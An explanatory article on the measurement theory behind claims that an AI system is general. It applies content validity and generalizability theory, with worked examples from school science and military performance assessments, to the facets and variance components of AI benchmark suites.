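# Defining the Universe of Tasks Behind Claims That an AI System Is General

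## What a claim that an AI system is general says about tasks

In artificial intelligence, a general system does well across a wide range of tasks, including tasks its makers never had in mind. A narrow system, such as a chess engine, does one kind of work. The more ambitious idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most people use the term for a machine that roughly matches humans across intellectual work. Nobody can test a system on every task, so anyone who calls a system general is using results on a few tasks to make a claim about many others. The worth of that claim depends on how the tested tasks relate to the rest. Educational and psychological testers have worked on the same problem since the early twentieth century, because an exam of fifty questions has to stand for a whole subject.

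Some people call an AI system general without naming any tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it welcomed the public to "the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

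Suppose someone calls a system general because it leads on a ten-benchmark index. (Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, averaged ten benchmarks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.) A listener still does not know which tasks the speaker means by "general", how the ten benchmarks were chosen, how much each one counts towards the total, or what score amounts to success.

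Calling an AI system general after testing it on a few tasks is like calling a cook good after eating three good dishes, say an omelette, a roast chicken and an apple tart. The dinner guest might mean that the cook is good at those three dishes, at everything on the restaurant's menu, or at anything a customer might ask for. If the cook chose the dishes, they are probably the cook's best. If the guest cares mostly about desserts, the tart should count for more than the omelette. "Good" might also mean either pleasant to eat or worth the price.

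### Samples and the universe they stand for

A *task* is a piece of work with a goal and a rule for scoring the result. An *item* is one scored question or problem, such as a single bug to fix in a single program. Items of the same kind, such as bug fixing or contract review, form a *task family*. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items published under one name with one scoring procedure. A *suite* is a set of benchmarks or task families reported together, often as one number, called an *index*.

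Tests evaluate a *system*, meaning a model together with its tools, prompts and settings. The same model can score very differently as part of different systems. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without written instructions. The AGI Society reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning state from one request to the next. These are two systems built on one model, so anyone making a claim about "Astra" has to specify which one they mean.

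The *universe of tasks* is every task the claim covers. The tested tasks are at best a *sample* of it. To draw a sample properly, a tester needs a *sampling frame*, which is a list of tasks or a rule for generating them. A restaurant's menu is a sampling frame. "Anything a customer might ask for" describes a universe, since people know roughly what the phrase means, but nobody has a list of everything in it.

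How much a tester can learn about a universe of tasks from a sample depends on how the sample was drawn. Suppose a menu has forty dishes, of which the cook makes thirty well and ten badly. If a guest picks three dishes at random, the chance that all three turn out well is about 41%, so even a fair draw of three will often make the cook seem better than they are. With ten random dishes, the chance that all turn out well falls below 4%. But if the cook chooses only dishes they make well, even a sample of thirty will contain no bad ones. A larger sample reduces the effect of luck but does not correct a biased choice, so the number of tasks in a test suite is weak evidence of its breadth.

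The weights given to benchmarks can change which system ranks higher, even if every answer stays the same. Suppose System A scores 80 on each of six coding benchmarks and 50 on each of four others, while System B scores 66 on all ten. If every benchmark counts equally, A leads by 68 to 66. If coding counts for half and everything else for the other half, B leads by 66 to 65. Neither scheme is a mistake, but each depends on a judgment about how much coding matters in the universe of tasks. Anyone who reports "the average" has made that judgment, perhaps without noticing.

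The definition of success involves a similar choice. In one office-automation benchmark in its current index, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a task if the system breaks a rule along the way, however much of the work it finished. A more lenient scorer would give credit for the finished part. A system can also lead on all ten benchmarks while failing most of the items in each, if its rivals do worse.

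### Reliability and validity

Testers need two statistics to say how far they can trust a set of scores. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, which measures their spread. If four cooks score 3, 5, 7 and 9, the mean is 6, the squared distances are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the variance is 5. If all four score 6, the variance is zero and the test does not distinguish between them. *Correlation* measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the cooks are tested on Monday and again on Thursday, a correlation near 1 means that those who did best on Monday also did best on Thursday, by about the same relative margins. A correlation near 0 means that Monday's scores don't help predict Thursday's.

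*Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines *reliability* as the extent to which scores agree across occasions of testing, editions of the test, or raters. *Validity* is the extent to which evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from the scores. A test can be highly reliable but have little validity. If a cook is tested only on three dishes they have practised for twenty years, they will get the same high marks every time, but those marks don't show how well they cook anything else.

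The textbook chapter *Validity*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark that produces almost the same ranking each time and passes every internal check. But its makers took the items from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are the ones whose training data included that site. The scores are reproducible because those models memorised the solutions. Adding more items from the same site would make the estimate more precise, but the conclusion that these models can code would be just as wrong.

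The older mathematics of reliability is *classical test theory*. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, give its basic equation, in which a person's observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that the person would get over endless repetitions with equivalent forms of the test. Errors average out to zero over those repetitions and have no correlation with true scores, so the variances simply add:

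σ²(X) = σ²(T) + σ²(E)

Reliability is then the share of observed variance that comes from true scores, σ²(T)/σ²(X). If the variance among the four cooks' scores is 5, with 4 from lasting differences between them and 1 from error, the reliability is 0.8. Testers can't observe T directly, but under the theory's assumptions this ratio equals the correlation between scores on two equivalent forms of the test, which they can calculate.

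Lee and Harris stress that a true score, despite its name, is an average over repetitions, and that the investigator decides what counts as a repetition. In their example, an investigator wants to know whether applicants to a degree programme would be ranked in the same order with different questions, possibly on a different day. If the investigator calculates reliability from a single sitting, the error won't include differences between days, and the reliability will probably be too high for the investigator's purpose.

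The same mistake is easy to make with AI systems. Running the same ten benchmarks twice shows how much a system's answers vary from run to run, but not how the system would do on ten other benchmarks. Anyone who wants to call the system general needs to repeat the test with new tasks, even if its results on the original tasks are highly reliable.

Classical test theory is also limited by what Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, calls a "single, undifferentiated random error term". Suppose the cook has a bad night. The guest may have ordered the one dish that the cook makes badly, the judge may dislike salt, or the oven may have run hot. All of these go into E, so a tester who finds E too large cannot tell whether to add dishes, judges or evenings, which cost different amounts and reduce different errors. Generalizability theory, which grew out of the classical theory, splits the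 error by source, with the choice of tasks as one source among several.

Psychometricians were slow to treat test questions as a sample. Lee Cronbach, the psychologist who did most to develop generalizability theory, recalled in his last paper (quoted by Lee and Harris) that they paid "virtually no attention" to the distinction between sample and population before 1951. They began to write generally about sampling items as well as people only after Frederic Lord set out the idea of random parallel tests in 1955.

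### Cronbach and Meehl on content validity

The statement that bears most directly on claims of generality also dates from 1955. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl wrote that a tester establishes *content validity* by "showing that the test items are a sample of a universe" that interests the investigator. They added that the tester ordinarily does this deductively, by defining the universe and then sampling systematically within it.

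To defend the ten-benchmark claim in this way, someone would first have to write down the universe of tasks that "general" covers, and then show that the ten benchmarks were chosen from it by a systematic procedure. Someone who collects ten available benchmarks and afterwards describes what they have in common has done this in the wrong order. The description may be accurate, but it would fit the ten benchmarks however odd a selection they were.

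Cronbach and Meehl also required that people accept the universe as the definition of what the test measures. A critic who thinks that general ability includes caring for a patient or repairing a boiler has no reason to accept a universe of desk work, however well the test samples it. For cases where nobody can point to a fully adequate universe or outside standard, they recommended another kind of evidence, *construct validity*. The tester proposes an underlying attribute, such as anxiety or reasoning, derives predictions from it, and checks them against data, often by looking at correlations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for example, examines fifty-six AI benchmarks to see whether those that are supposed to measure similar things correlate.

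A test can also be justified by what it predicts. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. A benchmark might similarly be included in an index because it predicts performance elsewhere well. Its defenders would then need evidence that it does, and it would matter much less whether its items are a fair sample.

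Later writers kept the core of the definition but argued about its name. In 1956 Roger Lennon defined content validity as requiring a person's test responses to represent those they would give to a "real or hypothetical universe of situations" (quoted in Sireci and Faulkner-Bond's 2014 paper, *Validity evidence based on test content*). Because the universe can be hypothetical, an AI tester can declare one whose members nobody has listed, but the definition doesn't include a way to sample from it. Samuel Messick and others objected that validity belongs to the interpretation of scores, not to a test's content. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond see the logic of this but think the dispute is mostly about naming. The objection is still useful for the ten-benchmark index, because ten high scores can be good evidence that a system is the best of those tested on these benchmarks but poor evidence that it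 is general.

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, provide the best available count of how often the makers of AI benchmarks sample in anything like the 1955 sense. They screened 46,114 articles from six major conferences on machine learning and language processing and reviewed 445 benchmark articles in detail. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, they found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking the items that are easiest to get, and that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 73% that did not rely on convenience sampling did not necessarily draw their items from a declared universe, because a benchmark's makers can avoid convenience sampling and still never say what their items stand for. The count also covers only single benchmarks,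 and anyone who combines ten of them into an index makes a second selection.

### Where the views divide

The main positions on claims of generality differ on whether the tested tasks are a sample of anything, whether a list exists to sample from, and how to weight the tasks. On the sampling view, the tested tasks are drawn from a universe that the tester has declared, and the tester can calculate how far the score generalizes beyond them. On the fixed-list view, an index summarizes only its own tasks at its own weights. Adherents of the work view think that catalogues of jobs and occupations already provide a usable list, and that employment or wages can supply the weights. On the ability view, the list should be of human abilities, and tasks matter only as ways of measuring them. On the formal view, the universe is every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the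 simpler ones. Sceptics answer that nobody has or could make a list of all tasks, so there is nothing to draw a representative sample from or attach weights to.

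## The sampling view: a score as one draw from a declared universe

On the sampling view, a test score matters for what it shows about untested conditions. A doctor who measures a patient's blood pressure wants to know the patient's usual pressure, so a reading is useful only if other readings would be much the same. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, discusses a study in which researchers took three readings from each of forty people in a laboratory, three more at home and three at work, taking each set on a single day. On an index where 1 means no error, a single systolic reading scored 0.84 in the laboratory and 0.38 at home. One laboratory reading is therefore a good guide to other laboratory readings on the same day. The 0.84 doesn't show how well that reading predicts the patient's pressure at home or next month, because neither the place nor the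 day varied in the calculation.

Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam built a general method on this idea in their 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam had already described generalizability theory in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (1965) as a theory of how well one can infer a "universe" score from a set of observations. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) treats generalizability theory as one of three prominent theories of measurement error, alongside classical test theory and item response theory, which models the chance that a person answers each question correctly.

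People who use test scores can't avoid generalizing from them, but the sampling view lets them do it openly. A teacher who treats a pupil's mark on five science tasks as a mark in science can state which tasks, examiners and days that claim covers, and estimate how much the mark would vary across them. Other people can then dispute that choice of universe or, if they accept it, use an estimate of error that fits the claim.

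### Declaring the universe

Brennan explains the vocabulary with an imaginary investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well people write. She needs essay prompts and raters, each of which is a *facet*, meaning a set of similar conditions of measurement. The prompts and raters that she would accept make up her *universe of admissible observations*. If she would accept any rater's mark on any prompt, the two facets are *crossed*. The people who write the essays are the *population* rather than a facet, because they are what she wants to measure.

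Smith decides which raters belong in this universe. She might admit only college instructors with a PhD in English, while another investigator is interested in marks from high-school English teachers. Both choices are valid, but Smith's results are of little use to the second investigator, who can know this only if Smith has described her raters.

Smith next runs a *G study* (generalizability study). She has a sample of people write on a sample of prompts, has several raters mark every essay, and estimates how much of the variation in the marks comes from each source. She then designs the test in a *D study* (decision study), using these estimates to work out how accurate a test with, say, three prompts and two raters would be.

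She must also declare a *universe of generalization* for the D study, which is the set of conditions to which she wants to extend the results of that test. It can be as wide as the universe of admissible observations or narrower. A facet is *random* if the tested conditions represent others like them, and *fixed* if they are the only ones that interest her. If she fixed every facet, the error would be zero by definition, because she would be making no claim beyond what she had observed.

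A person's *universe score* is the average they would get over every test of the same design that Smith could draw from the universe of generalization. It replaces the true score of classical test theory, which assumes that alternative forms of a test are equally difficult. Smith's alternative tests only have to be random draws from the same universe, so some will be harder than others. This difference leads to two kinds of error instead of one.

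### The California science assessment

In 1989–90 the California Assessment Program ran a voluntary science assessment in about 600 schools. Students rotated through five stations, spending about fifteen minutes at each. They worked out which materials conduct electricity, made a classification for leaves and adjusted it to fit a mystery leaf, ran tests on rocks to identify an unknown one, measured properties of water such as its temperature and volume, and tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three raters marked every student's written answers to all five tasks, from 0 for no attempt to 4 for outstanding work.

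Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, uses this assessment as a worked example, with tasks and raters both random. The mark X that student p gets on task t from rater r is a sum of eight parts:

X(ptr) = μ + ν(p) + ν(t) + ν(r) + ν(pt) + ν(pr) + ν(tr) + ν(ptr)

μ is the overall average. The next three parts are how far this student is above or below average, how easy this task is, and how generous this rater is. The parts with two letters are *interactions*. Suppose Ana beats Ben by a point on the rocks, and Ben beats Ana by a point on the leaves. The order of the students depends on the task, even though neither student is better overall and neither task need be harder. This is a person-by-task interaction, ν(pt). The last part is a residual, made up of the three-way interaction and everything else the design leaves out.

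The parts are uncorrelated, so their seven variances, called *variance components*, add up to the total variance of a single mark, which is 1.036 in the California data.

| Source | Component | Share of total | Divide by | Variance left in the average of 5 tasks and 3 raters | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons (p) | 0.298 | 29% | 1 | 0.298 | Universe-score variance |
| Tasks (t) | 0.092 | 9% | 5 | 0.018 | Absolute error |
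| Raters (r) | 0.003 | under 1% | 3 | 0.001 | Absolute error |
| Person by task (pt) | 0.493 | 48% | 5 | 0.099 | Relative and absolute error |
| Person by rater (pr) | 0.000 | 0% | 3 | 0.000 | Relative and absolute error |
| Task by rater (tr) | 0.002 | under 1% | 15 | 0.000 | Absolute error |
| Residual (ptr) | 0.148 | 14% | 15 | 0.010 | Relative and absolute error |

Nobody can observe these components directly. The spread of the students' averages, for instance, overstates the real differences between students, because some got tasks that happened to suit them. Testers correct for this with analysis of variance, which turns the marks into *mean squares*. The mean square for students, MS(p), is the variance of their averages multiplied by the fifteen marks behind each average. MS(pt) reflects how far students' marks on particular tasks depart from what their general level and the task's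 difficulty would predict, and MS(pr) does the same for raters. The estimate for persons is then

σ²(p) = [MS(p) − MS(pt) − MS(pr) + MS(ptr)] / (5 × 3)

The published components imply that MS(p) was about 6.10 and MS(pt) about 1.63. The person-by-rater component is zero, so the other two mean squares were equal and cancel. Subtracting 1.63 from 6.10 and dividing by fifteen gives 0.298.

The largest component is person by task, at 0.493. It is bigger than the component for persons, so a student's mark on a single task depends more on how well that task suits them than on their general level in science. The raters barely differed in generosity and ranked the students in much the same order.

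### From components to coefficients

One mark on one task is too little to judge a student on, so the D study uses averages. Averaging over five tasks divides every component that involves tasks by five, and averaging over three raters divides every component that involves raters by three, so a component that involves both is divided by fifteen. The component for persons, which the test is meant to detect, stays the same.

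*Relative error* is the error in a student's position compared with the other students. Only components that combine persons with something else contribute to it, since a hard set of tasks lowers everyone's marks and leaves the order alone:

σ²(δ) = σ²(pt)/5 + σ²(pr)/3 + σ²(ptr)/15 = 0.11

*Absolute error* is the gap between a student's observed average and the student's universe score. Here a hard set of tasks does count, because it makes a student look worse at science than they are. So do severe raters:

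σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(t)/5 + σ²(r)/3 + σ²(tr)/15 = 0.13

The *generalizability coefficient* compares the real differences between students with relative error, and the *dependability coefficient* compares them with absolute error:

Eρ² = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(δ)] = 0.298 / (0.298 + 0.108) = 0.73

Φ = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(Δ)] = 0.298 / (0.298 + 0.128) = 0.70

Eρ² is roughly the correlation to expect between two tests drawn at random from the same universe. If the same students took five other science tasks and three other raters marked them, the two sets of averages should correlate at about 0.73. When items are a test's only facet, the usual estimate of Eρ² equals Cronbach's alpha, the reliability statistic psychologists report most often. Φ can't be higher than Eρ², because absolute error includes all of the relative error.

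### More tasks help, and more raters barely do

The table also shows that only adding tasks can reduce the largest error term, 0.493/5. With five tasks, even an unlimited number of perfectly trained raters would leave relative error at 0.099 and Eρ² at 0.75, barely above the 0.73 from three raters.

With one rater, the relative error is (0.493 + 0.148) divided by the number of tasks. Eρ² is 0.79 with eight tasks and 0.81 with nine, so nine is the smallest number that reaches the common target of 0.80. Φ takes ten tasks to reach 0.80 because its error term also includes differences in difficulty.

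These results contradict a rule that many testers learned from classical test theory, that more observations make a score more reliable. Brennan points out that five tasks and three raters yield fifteen marks per student and a Φ of 0.70, whereas ten tasks and one rater yield only ten marks and a Φ of 0.80. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a longer test, also overestimates the gain from adding raters. With five tasks and one rater, Eρ² is 0.70. The formula predicts that doubling the number of marks will raise it to 0.82, but a second rater raises it only to 0.72. The formula assumes that extra marks reduce all error, but most of the error here comes from tasks, and a second rater doesn't reduce that part.

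Agreement between raters can therefore make a test look much better than it is. Suppose two raters mark the same students on the same single task. Their marks will correlate at about

[σ²(p) + σ²(pt)] / [σ²(p) + σ²(pt) + σ²(pr) + σ²(ptr)] = 0.791 / 0.939 = 0.84

The person-by-task component is now in the numerator. Both raters see Ana do well on the rocks task and give her a high mark, so her luck with that task counts as if it were her ability in science. When tasks are treated as random, the Eρ² for one task and one rater is only 0.32.

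Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". When a tester uses only one condition of a facet, the data don't show that the facet exists, and its interaction with persons is mistaken for real differences between people. Averaging repeated studies doesn't remove the error. A testing organisation might report high agreement between raters in dozens of analyses, each using a single, different essay prompt, but every analysis has the same flaw.

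### Claims about one test-taker

Both coefficients have the variance between test-takers in the numerator. This is appropriate for ranking, because errors of a given size disturb a ranking more when the test-takers are closer together. But it also makes the coefficients depend on who else took the test. If a selective school gave the California tasks to students of similar ability, so that σ²(p) fell from 0.298 to 0.03 while absolute error stayed at 0.128, Φ would drop from 0.70 to 0.19, even though the test would measure each student as accurately as before.

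Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, found a coefficient of only 0.04 for one task, one rater and one occasion in a group of 26 science students. They attributed this to the students' uniformly high scores as well as to large measurement error.

A claim that one student is competent in science doesn't involve other students, so it needs a different statistic. The *absolute standard error* is the square root of absolute error variance:

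σ(Δ) = √0.128 = 0.36

The standard error of 0.36 is in the same units as the marks. If errors are normally distributed, a student's observed average will be within 0.36 of their universe score about 68% of the time, and within about 0.7 of it 95% of the time. A student with an average of 2.5 on the 0-to-4 California scale could easily have a universe score of 2 ("satisfactory") or 3 ("competent").

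An investigator who knows how much precision they need can calculate how many tasks and raters to use. Brennan calculates that three tasks and one rater are enough for a 95% interval two points wide. Cutting the width to one point takes twelve tasks with one rater, or about ten tasks with three raters. If the pass mark is 2 and students do eight tasks with one rater, a tester who wants 95% confidence should pass students who average at least 2.6, fail those who average 1.4 or less, and test the rest further.

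The 0.36 is a kind of average over students, and some students are more erratic than others. A tester can instead estimate a *conditional* standard error from one student's own marks. For two marks, X₁ and X₂, Brennan gives it as |X₁ − X₂|/2. Marks of 1 and 3 give an average of 2 with a standard error of 1, and two marks of 2 give the same average with a standard error of 0. Two marks are far too few to trust either standard error, but the calculation doesn't require any other test-taker. The standard error reflects only differences between raters if both marks are for the same task, and differences between tasks as well if they are for different tasks.

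Often the question is whether a test-taker is above some threshold, which testers write as λ. For such cases Brennan and Michael Kane introduced another coefficient in 1977. They take two random tests from the same universe, subtract λ from a person's score on each and multiply the results. The product is positive if both tests put the person on the same side of the threshold, negative if they disagree, and large if both put the person far from it. Averaged over people and tests, the product is σ²(p) + (μ − λ)². Its highest possible value is the average when a test agrees perfectly with itself, which adds σ²(Δ). The coefficient is the ratio of the two:

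Φ(λ) = [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

For the California data, Brennan assumes for illustration an average mark of 2.5 and a threshold of 3. The squared distance between them is 0.25, from which Brennan subtracts about 0.02 because estimating the average from a sample makes the distance look slightly too large. The resulting coefficient, 0.80, is higher than the Φ of 0.70 because it is easier to tell whether people are above the threshold when most of them are some way from it.

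Φ(λ) includes differences between people, but it doesn't necessarily fall to zero when there are none. If σ²(p) is zero and one test-taker's universe score replaces the group's average, Φ(λ) becomes (μ − λ)² / [(μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]. With the California error variance of 0.128 and a threshold of 3, this is 0.95 for a student whose universe score is 1.5, 0.66 for one at 2.5, and zero for one at exactly 3. So the same test can be good enough to show that a weak student is below the threshold, but not to show which side of it a borderline student is on.

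### Tasks as the main source of error

The California results might have applied only to those five tasks or to school science. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter compared them with four other sets of data. In one, fifth- and sixth-graders did hands-on experiments, such as finding which paper towel soaks up the most water. In another, sixth-graders explained their answers to mathematics problems. The other two came from the armed forces. Retired non-commissioned officers watched Navy machinist's mates do eleven jobs in a ship's engine room, and watched Marine riflemen do thirty-five tasks, which included setting up a helicopter landing zone, performing CPR and measuring distances on a map. The examiners marked each step right or wrong.

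| Data | Test-takers | Person-by-task share of variance | Eρ² with one task and one rater | Tasks needed for an Eρ² of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science experiments | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

(Their eight tasks for California and Brennan's nine come from the same data. Eight give 0.79, which Shavelson and colleagues count as about 0.80.)

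The person-by-task interaction was the largest source of error in all five sets, and the components for raters were zero or negligible. The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. The mathematics figures, for example, come from only three tasks, too few to estimate precisely how much tasks vary. But the riflemen did thirty-five tasks, and their results showed the same pattern.

The result for raters also depends on training. Brennan cites studies from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers with no agreed marking scheme gave widely different grades to the same essays and geometry answers. The examiners in the 1993 studies had detailed schemes. Testers have learned how to make raters agree, but they have no comparable method for making people perform consistently across tasks.

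Shavelson and colleagues doubted that making tasks more alike would be a good way to get consistency. In one of their science tests, students connected electric circuits to six black boxes to work out what was inside each, choosing from the same five possibilities every time. Even though the puzzles were nearly identical, the interaction between student and box was the largest source of error. Each student tried each box only once, so random slips inflated that figure. The researchers concluded that variation between tasks "appears to be fact, not artifact".

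Even when making the tasks alike works, it narrows the universe. If an investigator replaces the five California tasks with five variations on the rock test, the coefficient will probably go up, but the universe will have shrunk from science to rocks. Measurement specialists call this the reliability–validity paradox. On the sampling view, it is better to keep the universe and draw more tasks from it.

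That makes the description of the universe very important, but generalizability theory has no rule for how wide the universe should be. An investigator who defines elementary science too broadly will overestimate how much tasks vary and underestimate how well scores generalize, and defining it too narrowly leads to the opposite errors. At minimum, Brennan requires that the investigator can defend the tested tasks as a reasonable representation of those they might have used.

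This requirement is easier to meet in some fields than in others. According to Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo (1998), in *On the Assessment of Science Achievement*, testers can sample tasks, at least approximately, from a concrete curriculum or from a military job whose tasks are set out in official doctrine. A state's general framework for science teaching is harder to sample from, because schools and classrooms interpret it differently. Brennan defends the assumption of strictly random sampling from an infinite universe as a useful idealization, but admits that it is "seldom if ever literally true". Sceptics consider this gap between assumption and practice much more serious.

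### Task and occasion

Four years after the 1993 results, Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel pointed out a flaw in the way researchers had been reading them. In most of these studies each student did each task once. If Ana did better on the rocks than her general level would predict, she might be good at rocks, or she might have had a good quarter of an hour. A design with one occasion can't separate the two. The component that researchers had labelled person by task was really the sum of two components:

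σ²(pt) + σ²(pto)

The second term, where o stands for occasion, is how much a student's performance on a particular task changes from day to day. This is another case of the problem of one, with the day as the hidden facet.

In 1993, Shavelson and colleagues reported a small study in which 26 students did two science tasks, the paper towels and an experiment on which environments sow bugs prefer, in May and again in October. The person-by-task-by-occasion component accounted for 59% of the variance, and the person-by-task component for 32%. If the students had been tested only in May, the researchers would have had to attribute the combined 91% to tasks. The person-by-occasion component was zero, so students didn't have generally good or bad days. One student might do better on the towels in May and on the bugs in October, while another did the reverse.

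The original researchers reanalyzed their data in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999) and agreed with the criticism. They concluded that both interactions had contributed to the large error they had blamed on tasks. They also revised their 1993 finding that a student's notebook could replace direct observation of an experiment but a computer simulation could not. The reanalysis put all three methods on an equal footing, though none was a very good substitute for another because students' performance varied so much across tasks and occasions.

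The correction affects how testers should reduce the error. If students have stable strengths, a tester can balance them out by sorting the tasks into similar groups, such as circuits and living things, and sampling from every group. Sorting does not reduce the error that comes from day-to-day fluctuations in performance on the same task.

The advice to use more tasks still holds, because every new task brings a new performance and averages out both kinds of error. Suppose a tester has time for eight performances per student, and the variance components are those from the May and October study, 0.63 for person by task and 1.16 for the three-way interaction. Eight different tasks done once each leave an error variance of (0.63 + 1.16)/8, or 0.22. Two tasks done four times each leave 0.63/2 + 1.16/8, or 0.46, because repeating a task does not reduce the person-by-task part. Repetition still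 helps explain why scores vary, but new tasks give a more accurate average for the same number of performances.

All of this relies on 26 students and two tasks. Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo described the study as perhaps the only one of how science performance assessments vary between occasions, since testing people twice is expensive. Brennan thought it imprudent to draw general conclusions from so little evidence, and recommended that testers at least run small studies with more than one occasion. Brennan's later paper on confounding suggests a similar remedy for any hidden facet, which is to run a side study where the same people face at least two conditions of that facet. The side study can be much smaller than the main test and still give a rough idea of how much of the error comes from each source.

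## The sampling view applied to AI systems

In a G study of AI, an AI system takes the place of the student in the California assessment, and task families such as bug fixing and contract review take the place of rocks and leaves. The system is the object of measurement, and the facets include the choice of families and the choice of grader. On this view, "the system is general" is a claim about the system's universe score across all the families the tester has declared.

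The tester first has to decide whether the claim is about a system or a model. An AI agent is a model inside a *scaffold* (or harness), the program that gives the model instructions and tools and controls when it is called again. A scaffold that suits one model may suit another less well. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which applies generalizability theory to agent leaderboards, counts this difference in fit as signal for someone choosing a complete system to deploy, and as error for someone ranking models apart from their scaffolds. A company that buys GPT-6 Astra together with the adapter that raised its ARC-AGI-3 score can treat the scaffold as fixed, but someone who calls the model itself general can't ignore its lower score without the adapter.

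### Seven facets

| Facet | Two conditions that could differ | Crossed or nested | Common practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task family | Bug fixing and contract review | Crossed with systems | A handful, picked by hand |
| Item | Two different bugs | Nested within families, crossed with systems | Hundreds or thousands |
| Prompt | Two wordings of the same request | Crossed with items if the wordings are general templates, nested within items if each item has its own paraphrases | One |
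| Tools and scaffold | Two programs that run the same model | Crossed with models if every model runs in each | One, or whichever each developer prefers |
| Run | Two attempts at the same item | Nested within each combination of the other conditions | One, or a few |
| Grader | Two judge models, or a judge model and a person | Crossed with families if the same graders mark everything, nested if each family has its own | One |
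| Model version | A May release and an August release under one name | Nested within systems | Whichever is current |

(A judge model is a language model that marks other models' answers.)

Items are nested within families because each item, such as a bug or a contract, belongs to only one family. Nesting elsewhere is often a choice, and it can make two causes hard to separate. For example, if automatic tests mark the code and a judge model marks the essays, a low average on essays could mean that essays are harder or that the judge model marks more strictly.

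A tester who uses only one prompt, scaffold and grader runs into Brennan's "problem of one" three times over. The estimate of the variance between systems is really

σ²(s) + σ²(s × prompt) + σ²(s × scaffold) + σ²(s × grader) + …

so the coefficient comes out too high. Benchmark publishers rarely check. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the variance due to prompts, to temperature (a setting for how random a model's output is) or to interactions.

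Running each system only once on each item causes a milder problem. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a tester then can't tell whether a pass came from a particular strength on that item or from a lucky attempt. Both go into the residual, which already counts as error, so the tester learns less about the causes but doesn't overstate reliability.

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. With 100 items, five prompts, three scaffolds and three runs, each system has to make 4,500 attempts. If three graders mark each attempt, they have to give 13,500 marks in total. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies the conditions likely to change in real use. The main evaluation can then concentrate on the facets that the pilot shows to matter.

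### Six families or sixty

Suppose a G study of AI systems produced the variance components below. The figures are hypothetical. Every system attempts every item, and items are nested within families. Graders mark each item 0 or 1, and the average mark is 0.71.

| Source | Component | Variance left with 6 families of 500 items | Variance left with 60 families of 50 items | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
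| Systems | 0.010 | 0.01000 | 0.01000 | Universe-score variance |
| Families | 0.030 | 0.00500 | 0.00050 | Absolute error |
| Items within families | 0.060 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | Absolute error |
| System by family | 0.015 | 0.00250 | 0.00025 | Relative and absolute error |
| Residual | 0.090 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | Relative and absolute error |

The components add up to 0.205, about the variance of any pass-or-fail mark with an average of 0.71 (0.71 × 0.29 = 0.206). The system component has a standard deviation of 0.10, so a typical system scores about ten points above or below the average. The system-by-family component has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a system's score on one family is typically about twelve points above or below what its general level and the family's difficulty would predict.

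Both tests have 3,000 items. A tester who divides each component by the number of families or items it averages over gets these results:

| | 6 families of 500 items | 60 families of 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| Eρ² (order of the systems) | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Φ (level of the score) | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Absolute standard error | 0.087 | 0.028 |

A claim that one system is more general than another depends on Eρ², and a claim that a system can do most of the tasks in the universe depends on the absolute standard error. With six families, a system that scores 0.71 has a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.88, so it could fail anywhere from nearly half of its tasks to one in eight. With sixty families, the interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.77.

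Many testers would instead treat the 3,000 items as independent draws and calculate a standard error of √(0.71 × 0.29 / 3,000), or about 0.008, which gives an interval from 0.69 to 0.73. The true standard error on the six-family test is more than ten times as large, because 500 bugs from one family still count as only one draw from the families. Rankings have the same problem. The standard error of the gap between two systems on this test is 0.071, so a five-point lead is less than one standard error, though counting items alone would make it look like more than four standard errors.

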